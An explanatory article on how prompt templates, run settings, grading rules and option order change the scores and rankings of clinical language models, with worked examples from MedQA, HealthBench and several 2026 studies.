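# Prompt templates and reproducibility in evaluations of clinical language models

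## What goes into a score for a clinical language model

A language model is a program that generates text in response to a written input, the prompt. Doctors and patients ask language models medical questions, and hospitals use them for paperwork such as clinical notes and billing codes. To find out which model does this work best, researchers and developers run evaluations, in which they send the same medical questions to several models, grade the answers, and rank the models by average grade.

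A ranking of clinical language models depends on both the models and the evaluator's decisions. In 2026, two comparisons involving OpenEvidence, an AI answer service for clinicians, produced opposite rankings. Explaining such a disagreement requires examining the steps between a collection of medical questions and a published score.

### Collecting and sampling the cases

A case is one test item: an exam question, a description of a patient, or a real question from a clinician or patient. The evaluator also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* lists four components: the material the model must read, an instruction, a reference response and a metric. In its worked example, the material is a note about a 70-year-old man with poorly controlled blood pressure, unstable clotting tests and a past serious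 bleed. The instruction is to calculate his HAS-BLED score, a measure of bleeding risk. The reference response is 4 and the metric is exact match. GPT-4o answered 4 and was marked correct, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B-instruct answered 3 and received no credit.

Few evaluators write all their own cases. Four public test sets turn up again and again.

- MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 English questions from real and mock US exams, each with four options, and set aside 1,273 of them for testing. Their best system got 36.7% of the English test right; five years later Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) put the accuracy of language models at about 99%.
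- MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, collected 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects, most of them a single short sentence. The test set has 6,150 questions and a separate development set has 4,183, from a different exam.
- PubMedQA tests the reading of research. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, took papers whose titles are questions, removed the conclusion from each abstract, and had two annotators with medical training label 1,000 of them "yes", "no" or "maybe". Half of those form the test set. About 55% of the labels are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 55%.
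- HealthBench, from OpenAI, has 5,000 conversations about health and no answer options. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, meaning a list of things that a good reply should or should not contain, with points attached.

The evaluator then decides which cases to use. These cases, called the case set, determine what kind of clinical work the score describes. MedHELM, a suite of medical tests from Stanford, uses at most 1,000 cases from each of its datasets and covers five kinds of clinical work. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses only conversations about mental health. A language model screened all 5,000 HealthBench conversations, three clinicians reviewed the candidates, and 610 were kept.

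### Putting a case into a template

Before giving a case to the model, the evaluator inserts it into a prompt template, a fixed text used for every case. The template contains the instructions, the answer format and sometimes a few worked examples. The invented exam question below uses a template, shown in italics, that allows only a letter as the answer.

> *Answer the multiple-choice question below. Reply with one letter and nothing else.*
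>
> A 58-year-old man has had pain and swelling in his right big toe for three days. Six weeks ago he started hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped, negatively birefringent crystals. How did the new drug most likely contribute?
>
> A) It increased the absorption of purines from the gut. B) It reduced the excretion of uric acid by the kidneys. C) It damaged the cartilage of the joint. D) It raised the level of calcium in the joint fluid.

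And here is the same question in a template that requires an explanation first.

> *Read the exam question below. Explain step by step how you reach your answer. Then finish with a line of the form "Answer: X", where X is A, B, C or D.*
>
> A 58-year-old man has had pain and swelling in his right big toe for three days. Six weeks ago he started hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped, negatively birefringent crystals. How did the new drug most likely contribute?
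>
> A) It increased the absorption of purines from the gut. B) It reduced the excretion of uric acid by the kidneys. C) It damaged the cartilage of the joint. D) It raised the level of calcium in the joint fluid.

The medical question is the same in both prompts, and the right answer is B (the man has gout, and the drug makes the kidneys retain uric acid). With the second template, the model writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. An evaluator who ran all 1,273 MedQA test questions in both templates would send each model 2,546 prompts, which together make up the prompt set.

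Templates usually come from earlier work. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of 30 medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues used each test's original prompt if one existed, and otherwise a prompt in common use among evaluators. They wrote their own only when neither was available. If a prompt did not specify the output format, they added a short system prompt (instructions that apply to the whole conversation) that included a request to think step by step.

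### Sending the prompts

The evaluator next chooses the settings for running each model. The best known is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word. Other settings cap the length of the reply or the amount of reasoning before it.

Warner and colleagues ran every model at the settings its developer recommends. Flathers and colleagues requested temperature 0 for every model and ran those that reject the setting at their defaults. Fewer and fewer models can be run at temperature 0, so the second policy is less uniform than it sounds. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested fourteen commercial deployments, each consisting of one model accessed through one provider's service. Eight rejected temperature 0, and four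 accepted it but ignored it, according to the provider's own documentation.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring refusals. In the mental-health comparison, Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal to 10 of the 610 conversations. Flathers and colleagues graded the refusals as they stood, which gave the model an overall score of 0.620 and third place behind Kimi K2.6 at 0.627 and GPT-5.5 at 0.624. Excluding those ten conversations raises Claude Opus 5's score to 0.631, above the other two models' scores on the full set. The top five models were statistically tied, so neither ranking means much, but a table of scores alone would not show that.

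### Grading the answers

A program that grades exam questions by comparing letters can miss a correct answer if the model replies in another form. Warner and colleagues found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a short answer, and they built a grader that accepts the letter, the text of the option, or both.

Free-text replies have to be read to be scored, and HealthBench uses a model judge for this, a language model that grades the output of other models. The judge checks the reply against each of the physicians' criteria separately. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful or misleading content. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

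Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for advising urgent care, 5 points for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and −6 for suggesting a drug dose without asking about kidney disease. A reply that advises urgent care and suggests the dose scores (8 − 6) / 13, or about 0.15. A reply that only suggests the dose scores −6/13, or about −0.46.

Published descriptions of HealthBench differ in how they handle negative scores. Flathers and colleagues, who used OpenAI's own scoring code, average the scores across conversations and then clip the average to between 0 and 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows the same order. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead clips each reply's score at 0 before averaging. Suppose one model scores −0.4 and 0.8 on two conversations and another scores 0.3 on both. Averaging first gives the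 first model 0.2 and the second 0.3. Clipping first turns −0.4 into 0, which raises the first model's average to 0.4 and puts it ahead. Clipping first therefore favours models that produce harmful replies, because their negative scores count as 0.

### Averaging and ranking

The last step is arithmetic. Write m for the model, p for the template and C for the case set, with n cases in it. If g(m, p, c) is the grade that model m earns on case c under template p, the score is the mean grade:

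A(m, p, C) = [sum of g(m, p, c) over all cases c in C] / n

For exam questions, each grade is 0 or 1, and the score is the share of questions the model got right. For HealthBench, each grade is the fraction worked out above. The ranking orders the models by A, with p and C held fixed. The notation leaves out the run settings and the grader, which also have to stay the same for every model.

Since the template is part of the formula, a new template p′ will usually give new scores. Whether it gives a new ranking is a separate matter. Call the change in a model's score its gain:

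gain(m) = A(m, p′, C) − A(m, p, C)

Suppose model 1 scores 82% and model 2 scores 79% under the first template. If the second template raises both scores by five points, to 87% and 84%, model 1 still leads. If it raises model 1's score by one point and model 2's by five, to 83% and 84%, model 2 leads. In general, the trailing model overtakes the leader only when its gain exceeds the leader's by more than the original gap. The same holds for a change of case set, settings or grader.

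The judges in the mental-health comparison come close to this harmless case. Flathers and colleagues had three model judges grade the same stored replies from 20 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades were 0.077 above the overall mean and Claude Haiku 4.5's were 0.045 below it, yet the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was between 0.926 and 0.947. But the 0.122 difference between those two judges is about forty times the gap between first and second place, so a score from one judge can't be compared directly with a score from another.

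Models near the top of the scale also cannot gain as much as weaker ones. A model that already scores 99% on MedQA can gain at most one point, while a weaker model may gain ten.

### Repeatability, prompt sensitivity and reproducibility

Running an evaluation a second time can mean sending the same prompts again, sending reworded prompts, or handing the published description to another team.

Repeatability is whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Suzuki measured it on paperwork for blood glucose meters, where the model had to label a requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". He sent 70 prompts to each of the fourteen deployments, five times a day on two consecutive days. Twelve of the fourteen changed their label on at least one prompt. On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 returned all three labels within five runs. The prompts concerned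 regulatory documents rather than patients, but the main cause Suzuki identified does not depend on the subject. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and tiny rounding differences that depend on the batch can change which word the model chooses. When he ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on his own server with software that removes this effect, every repeat was byte-for-byte identical. With the software switched off and several requests arriving at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, though the label changed on only 5.

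That last difference matters for grading, because wording varies far more than content. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) covers five models that each answered the same consumer health questions ten times at a low temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of replies were worded uniquely, but their similarity in meaning was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. However, in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between consistency and diagnostic accuracy.

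Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or score change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A simple way to test it is to shuffle the answer options. When Warner and colleagues did this on M-ARC, a small multiple-choice test in the *Medmarks* collection, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 0.11. Part of that gap could have been ordinary variation between runs, so they repeated the test with the order fixed, and the gap shrank to 0.02. For GPT-5.1, it shrank from 0.05 to 0.03. Most of Grok 4's variation therefore came from the order of the options, but for GPT-5.1 it is hard to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation with so few runs.

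An evaluation is reproducible if another team, following the published report, obtains the same scores and ranking. To check their own set-up before relying on it, Flathers and colleagues reran OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on the 1,000 conversations of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset, with the same judge and judging settings. They got 0.157 against the published 0.16. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical models, used Gemma 4 31B as judge instead of GPT-4.1. Its scores for the model gpt-oss-120b were 6.9 points above OpenAI's published figure on the full HealthBench, 11.6 points above on HealthBench-Hard and 6.4 points below on a third subset. The project therefore compares models only under a single judge and does not compare its scores with published ones.

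"Reproducibility" has a second meaning in this literature. The definition above is close to the one in the Association for Computing Machinery's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), which counts a result as reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same experimental set-up. Shyr and colleagues instead adapt a definition from the US Food and Drug Administration, agreement between measurements under different conditions that the tester fixes in advance. Their conditions are five diagnostic prompts, each built to elicit a different style of reasoning. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) also compares answers across five prompt variants. In both papers, a high "reproducibility" score means that the model's answers stay close in meaning when the prompt changes, which is not evidence that a second team would get the same numbers.

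## How the wording of instructions changes scores and rankings

To measure how a prompt template affects a ranking, an evaluator keeps the cases, models, settings and grader the same and changes only the template. In the notation above, the evaluator holds C fixed and calculates A(m, p, C) for every model m and template p, which gives a grid of scores with one row per model and one column per template. Each row shows how much one model's score depends on the wording, and each column gives the ranking that an evaluator using only that template would have published.

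### Measures of prompt sensitivity

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models that anyone can download and run on 200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Every model saw each question in five styles: the original wording, a formal clinical version, a plain-language version, a "roleplay" version that told the model to answer as a practising physician, and a "direct" version with only the question and its options. The table shows the percentage of MedQA questions that four of the models got right. The numbers in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, and the last two columns are calculated from the scores.

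| Model | Original | Formal | Simplified | Roleplay | Direct | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 47.5 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Mistral (7) | 45.5 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 50.5 | 16.5 | 5.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8) | 44.5 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 48.0 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2) | 39.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The spread is the model's score under its best template minus its score under its worst. For Phi-3 Mini, that is 48.0 − 26.5 = 21.5 points. The spread uses only two of the scores. Adding templates can increase it but never decrease it, so a spread over twelve templates is not comparable with a spread over five.

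The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance between each score and the model's mean. Phi-3 Mini's mean is 41.2 and its standard deviation is 7.6, mostly because of the roleplay style.

Neither number says whether the ranking changed, because a template that moves every score equally leaves the order as it was. The mean Spearman rank correlation measures the order directly. For two templates, rank the models under each, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

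ρ = 1 − 6 × [sum of d² over all models] / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models. The result is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With more than two templates, the evaluator computes ρ for every pair and takes the mean.

Here are the ranks for the three styles that leave the question's own wording alone.

| Model | Original | Roleplay | Direct |
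|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With four models the formula becomes ρ = 1 − [sum of d²] / 10. Between original and roleplay, the rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 6, and ρ is 0.4. Between original and direct, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ is again 0.4. Between roleplay and direct, every model moves two places, the squares add up to 16, and ρ is −0.6. The mean of the three is about 0.07, so the ranking under one of these styles barely predicts the ranking under another. Over all five styles the mean is about 0.35.

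Much of that disorder is due to chance. With 200 questions, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, and Hariprasad found no significant difference in overall MedQA accuracy between Llama 3.2 and either Phi-3 Mini or Gemma 2. Models with nearly equal accuracy can swap ranks even when a change in wording has no effect. Phi-3 Mini's loss of 21.5 points is too large to be explained by chance, but the scoring, which the next section covers, may have contributed to it. Replies were limited to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and 10.5% of Phi-3 Mini's MedQA replies contained no valid answer.

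In the published scores, Llama 3.2 did best on PubMedQA with a roleplay prompt (65.0%), although Hariprasad concludes that such prompts lower accuracy for every model on every dataset.

Scores can also hide changes in individual answers, since a model can get the same number of questions right under two templates but not the same questions. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, therefore use the flip rate, the share of cases on which the answer changes when they paraphrase the prompt. They tested models on reading patient records and found that higher accuracy did not guarantee a lower flip rate. Hariprasad's consistency score is similar. It measures, for each question, the share of the five styles under which the model gives its most common answer. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on all three datasets and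 the lowest accuracy of the four models in the table, and it often gave the same wrong answer across styles.

### Instructions from health professionals

Hariprasad designed the five styles for the experiment, whereas an earlier clinical study collected instructions from people who might use such a model at work. For *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) hired 20 health professionals, including physicians, surgeons, nurses and medical writers, from countries such as the United States, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Each received a description of every task and an invented clinical note, and wrote an instruction for the model. The team excluded those who left tasks unfinished or whose instructions missed the point of the task, leaving 12 people.

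All 16 tasks used real patient records. Ten were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has diabetes or will die in hospital. The other six involved extracting items from a note, such as every drug mentioned. Seven open models, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, did every task under each of the 12 instructions.

For the yes-or-no tasks, the team measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A model's preference for "yes" over "no" can serve as a score for each patient, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

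For the extraction tasks, the measure was F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the listed items that are right, and recall is the share of the right items that made the list:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a note names ten drugs and the model lists eight, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67.

The gap between the best and worst instructions reached 0.6 in AUROC and 0.4 in F1, but these were the largest gaps among many combinations of model and task, and the typical effect was smaller. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so where the gap was 0.6, the worst instruction scored 0.4 or less, which is worse than guessing. Mistral 7B averaged 0.987 at recognising diabetes, with a standard deviation of 0.011 across the 12 instructions. Clinical Camel, a medical model, averaged 0.517 at recognising alcohol abuse, with a standard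 deviation of 0.177, on a test of only 86 patients.

On the yes-or-no tasks, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the permitted answers as its first word, rather than reading its written answers. Badly formatted replies therefore can't explain the swings in AUROC.

Averaged across instructions, Mistral 7B came first on eight of the ten yes-or-no tasks, often by a wide margin. On predicting death in hospital, Llama 2 13B averaged 0.794 and Mistral 7B 0.777, each with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so an evaluator using one instruction could easily have found either model ahead. To some extent, the same instructions worked well or badly across models, which limits the effect of wording on the ranking. One participant's prompts ranked near the top for most models on several tasks, and another's were repeatedly near the bottom.

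The study probably overstates the variation that a hospital would see, because the participants never saw what their instructions produced and could not revise them. When the team split the patients in the mortality task by race, the AUROC of one medical model, Asclepius, differed between White and non-White patients by up to 0.35, depending on the instruction. An average score would not show this difference. Only 49 of the 160 patients were non-White, so the 0.35 figure is imprecise.

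### When a new prompt changes the leader

Public leaderboards usually test every model with one fixed prompt. A team at Stanford asked what would happen to one if the prompt changed. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, joined HELM, Stanford's framework for running many models on the same tests (MedHELM is its medical branch), to DSPy, a programming tool that builds and tunes prompts automatically. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods:

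- HELM's standard prompt
- the same instruction in DSPy's layout
- DSPy's layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning
- BFRS, an optimiser that searches for helpful worked examples to add
- MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches for both examples and better instructions.

Three of the benchmarks were general and four were medical. HeadQA and MedBullets contain exam questions. In Medec the model has to find errors in clinical text, and in MedCalc-Bench it has to calculate a value from a patient note.

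When Aali and colleagues scored each model by its best prompting method instead of HELM's standard prompt, average accuracy rose by about 6 points and the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The order changed on all three general benchmarks and on two medical ones, MedCalc-Bench and Medec, but stayed the same on the two sets of medical exam questions.

The most striking change was on MedCalc-Bench, where the top-ranked model differed between wordings of the instructions. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 notes on which each of the top two models got the right value. The 95% intervals are about three points either way.

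| Prompting method | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 34.0 | 21.0 |
| Same instruction, DSPy layout | 33.4 | 20.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.2 | 35.3 |
| BFRS | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| MIPROv2 | 34.3 | 34.7 |

Under the standard prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. The ranking reverses when each model's best score is used, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gains 14.3 points, to 35.3%, while o3 Mini gains 0.7, to 34.7%.

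That lead is six notes in a thousand, far inside the intervals. The two best scores also come from different prompts, step-by-step reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and BFRS for o3 Mini (a later section covers whether each model should get its own best prompt). If both models use BFRS, o3 Mini leads by 0.6 points instead. The new prompts closed a gap too large to be due to chance, but they did not establish a new leader.

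Some of the other ranking changes are better supported. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% under the standard prompt. With each model's best prompt, GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2%, with uncertainty intervals of only about two points.

Most of the improvement came with the request for reasoning, which made little difference to o3 Mini, a model that reasons before it answers anyway. Moving the standard instruction into DSPy's layout is closer to a change in presentation alone, and it raised the average across all models and benchmarks only from 60.5% to 61.4%. Some individual scores changed more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 62.8% to 58.3% on Medec, and the small model Qwen3 4B rose from 4.7% to 11.5% on MedCalc-Bench.

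MedCalc-Bench also shows a weakness of rank correlation, which can be high even when the top model changes. The top two of the six models swapped places between the standard ranking and the best-prompt ranking, as did the bottom two, but ρ is still 0.89.

Rewording prompts tends to change the middle of longer rankings the most. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts. The mean Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.615 on single metrics and 0.683 on the overall score, and one model moved seven places in the overall ranking. The strongest and weakest groups of models stayed apart under every version. On one metric, the average score was 0.028 higher with the most specific prompt than with the most generic, while the best and worst models were 0.121 apart. A shift of that size can move a model past several close neighbours,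 but not from the bottom to the top.

### Does medical training make a model less sensitive?

Extra training on medical text might make a model less sensitive to how a medical instruction is worded. The fairest test is to compare the model with the general model it was built from. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues included three such pairs. The table averages their published results over the ten yes-or-no tasks (AUROC) and the six extraction tasks (F1). The standard deviations are calculated across the 12 instructions, then averaged over tasks.

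| Model | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Mean F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (general) | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Asclepius (medical) | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 13B (general) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Clinical Camel (medical) | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Alpaca (general) | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| MedAlpaca (medical) | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

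In two of the three pairs, the medical model scored lower than its general counterpart. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest that the medical models' training data, often synthetic notes, did not resemble real records closely enough. They also describe the medical models as especially brittle, but the averages are more mixed on this point. Asclepius varied less than Llama 2 7B on both kinds of task. Clinical Camel varied about as much as Llama 2 13B on the yes-or-no tasks and more on extraction. MedAlpaca varied more than Alpaca on the yes-or-no tasks, but Alpaca scored barely better than guessing, so it had little room to vary.

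A model's stability across wordings has to be judged alongside its accuracy. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared two pairs of models that read medical images, Gemma with MedGemma and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med. They asked each model for the diagnosis in six wordings on 100 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. Gemma was right on 15% to 56% of the images, depending on the wording, and MedGemma on 56% to 76%. LLaVA was right on 50% to 64%, and LLaVA-Med on exactly 50% every time.

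By those figures, medical training made both models less sensitive to wording, but Gemma's 15% came from a wording under which it declined to give a clear answer on 84 of the 100 images. LLaVA-Med's F1 scores imply that it never diagnosed pneumonia under two of the wordings and diagnosed it in every image under the other four. Its accuracy was the same under all six wordings, even though its answers reversed completely. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found a milder form of this one-sidedness in text when they asked a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B and the general version whether terms in patient notes were jargon. Of the 368 items that the medical model got wrong and the general model got right, 367 were ordinary terms that the medical model called jargon.

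In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question about 1,000 chest X-rays in four different wordings. They measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In one experiment, MedGemma scored 0.65, its successor MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.42, and general open models ranged from 0.05 to 0.80. These results cannot isolate the effect of medical training because the experiment did not include the general model that MedGemma was built on.

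Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, included a medical model and a general one of the same size, MedGemma 1.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, but their answers varied too much for the comparison to work. When Xia sent the same prompt three times, Gemma gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 27.3% of cases and MedGemma in 17.8%. The effect of rewording can't be separated from that much variation, and Xia leaves the question open.

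*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) compared two general models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, with three medical ones, ClinicalBERT, BioLlama3 and BioBERT, on 100 MedMCQA questions. Alkaeed replaced medical terms with synonyms in one version of the questions and rearranged the sentences in another. The share of valid responses was 98% to 99% for all five models on the unaltered questions, about 96% with synonyms, and 93% to 95% with rearranged sentences. Rearranging the sentences lowered the share by 4.6 and 5.0 points for the general models and by 4.7 to 5.8 points for the medical models.

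Those results favour neither group, and they are much milder than the paper's warning that models "often break down" when sentences are reordered would suggest. They are also hard to interpret. Alkaeed's formula counts valid responses, whether or not they are correct, yet in one of the paper's worked examples a reply is marked as a failure because the diagnosis is wrong. The other measures compare the wording of replies with a reference text, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation or a change in disease stage. The models are also old, and two of them, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, were designed to analyse text, not to write answers.

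The paired comparisons give no reason to assume that a medical model will be steadier when the wording changes. Training in following instructions may matter more. Hariprasad's fifth model, Meditron 7B, was trained on many medical papers and guidelines but not to follow instructions. It scored 4.0% on MedQA in the original style and 30.5% in the direct style, and 99% of its PubMedQA replies contained no usable answer. Medical training can also change which prompts help. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* that step-by-step prompts lowered MedGemma's accuracy.

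### From small and older models to current ones

The largest swings in these studies come from models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, many of them several generations old. Such models also have weaknesses beyond sensitivity to wording. On PubMedQA, three of Hariprasad's four instruction-trained models scored below the roughly 55% that a model would get by always answering "yes". Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger commercial models. Changes like those on MedCalc-Bench should also be rarer when every model in a comparison already reasons before answering, because asking for reasoning would then help none of them much.

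Size alone may not protect a model from changes in wording. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested a different kind of rewording, with cases told in a patient's voice instead of a clinician's, on 12 open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate (a correlation of 0.51), but they lost about as much accuracy from the change of voice as smaller ones (a correlation of −0.06). With only 12 models in a narrow range of sizes, the study could have missed a modest effect of size.

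Evidence on stronger models is thinner and mostly reassuring. In the X-ray experiment where MedGemma scored 0.65, Restrepo and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro. In a second experiment, with unrelated old reports added to the prompt, the two models scored 0.95 and 0.96. At a kappa of 0.75, a model that calls half the X-rays abnormal still gives different verdicts under two wordings on roughly one X-ray in eight. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, at least for GPT-5, which the team could not run at temperature 0.

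Xia tested newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, on 400 real cases in six versions, worded as if from patients who were anxious, very polite, less educated and so on. Each model's diagnostic accuracy varied by less than three points. However, Xia kept the instructions fixed, so the result applies to the wording of the case, not the evaluator's template. The cases were also typical presentations of common conditions, and the three models got 97% to 99% of them right, which left little room for accuracy to vary.

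Rankings can still change when models are less sensitive to wording, because the gaps between the best models have also shrunk. On Xia's Chinese cases, GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 97.9% and 99.1% across the six versions and Claude Fable 5.2 between 97.5% and 98.2%. On the English translations the order was reversed, with Claude Fable 5.2 between 98.4% and 99.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra between 98.0% and 98.9%. With scores this close, a template that helps one of these models by one point can change which ranks first. GPT-6.2 Sol, a less capable model of the same generation as Astra, scored between 91.3% and 94.0% on the Chinese cases, so a one-point shift would not bring it near the top.

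## Answer format, option order, examples and answer extraction

Besides the wording of the instructions, a prompt template sets the order of the answer options, the form of the reply, any solved examples and any request for reasoning. Each of these can change a score, and so can the rule for extracting the answer from the reply.

Sadanandan and Behzadan varied these choices while testing the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on the 4,183 development questions of MedMCQA, at temperature 0 and with replies capped at 256 tokens. The table shows the model's accuracy under five templates and how often its recorded answer was option A. Option A was the correct answer to 32.2% of the questions.

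| Template | Accuracy (%) | Answered A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reply with just the letter | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Three solved examples, then the question | 35.7 | 76.0 |
| Three solved examples and a request for reasoning | 40.8 | 68.4 |
| Question and options with no instruction | 43.0 | 41.2 |

Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, and adding solved examples lowered it by 11.9. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so both drops are too large to be due to chance. Their causes are harder to establish, because some of the loss may have come from errors in how the program extracted answers from the replies.

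### The order of the options

A model has position bias if it favours an option because of its place in the list. MedGemma chose A too often under every template. Sadanandan and Behzadan measure the bias as the average gap, over the four letters, between a letter's share of the model's answers and its share of the right answers. They report a bias of 0.14 for the letter-only template and 0.47 with solved examples, but applying their formula to their published answer shares gives 0.07 and 0.22. The examples roughly tripled the bias on either set of figures.

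They also reordered the options in four ways: shuffling them, shifting them by one place, shifting them by two places, and swapping only the wrong options. On average, MedGemma's prediction changed on 59.1% of questions. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to between 20.2% and 27.3% under the first three reorderings. It stayed at 47.6% under the fourth, which left the right answer in place.

These figures probably overstate the effect. In a separate test on 1,000 of the questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran four orderings of each question and mapped every answer back to the original options. Average accuracy was 45.1%, and the answers agreed across orderings 70% of the time. If reordering cut accuracy to between 20% and 27%, that average should have been nearer 30%. The first experiment may have compared letters without accounting for options that had moved, though the published results do not settle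 this. In that case, a model that chose the same option each time would seem to change its answer, and a right answer would count as wrong.

A majority vote over the four orderings raised accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0% but required four times as much inference. Without this step, position bias can affect model rankings, because it differs between models. On MedMCQA, a model that tends to choose A scores higher as a result, because A is the correct answer more often than any other letter.

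### Solved examples and sample answers

Solved examples are meant to show a model what kind of answer the evaluator wants. With three solved examples in the prompt, MedGemma answered A to 76% of the questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model picked up accidental patterns from the examples.

A single letter in the instructions may be enough to sway a model's answers. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, examined an existing benchmark whose instructions ended with a sample reply, "Correct answer is B". They compared the models' choices with the answer key and found that the models leaned towards B. They then wrote a shorter instruction with no sample letter and, where possible, used constrained generation, in which the software lets the model produce only permitted answers. The table shows average accuracy for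 five of the 21 models over seven sets of exams, five in Polish and two in English.

| Model | With the sample answer (%) | New instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Bielik-11B | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9 | 63.1 |
| PLLuM-70B | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Meditron3-70B | 16.8 | 55.8 |

Eighteen of the 21 models improved under the new instruction, and two Polish-language models changed order. Bielik-11B led PLLuM-70B by 15.6 points under the old instruction but trailed it by 1.3 points under the new one.

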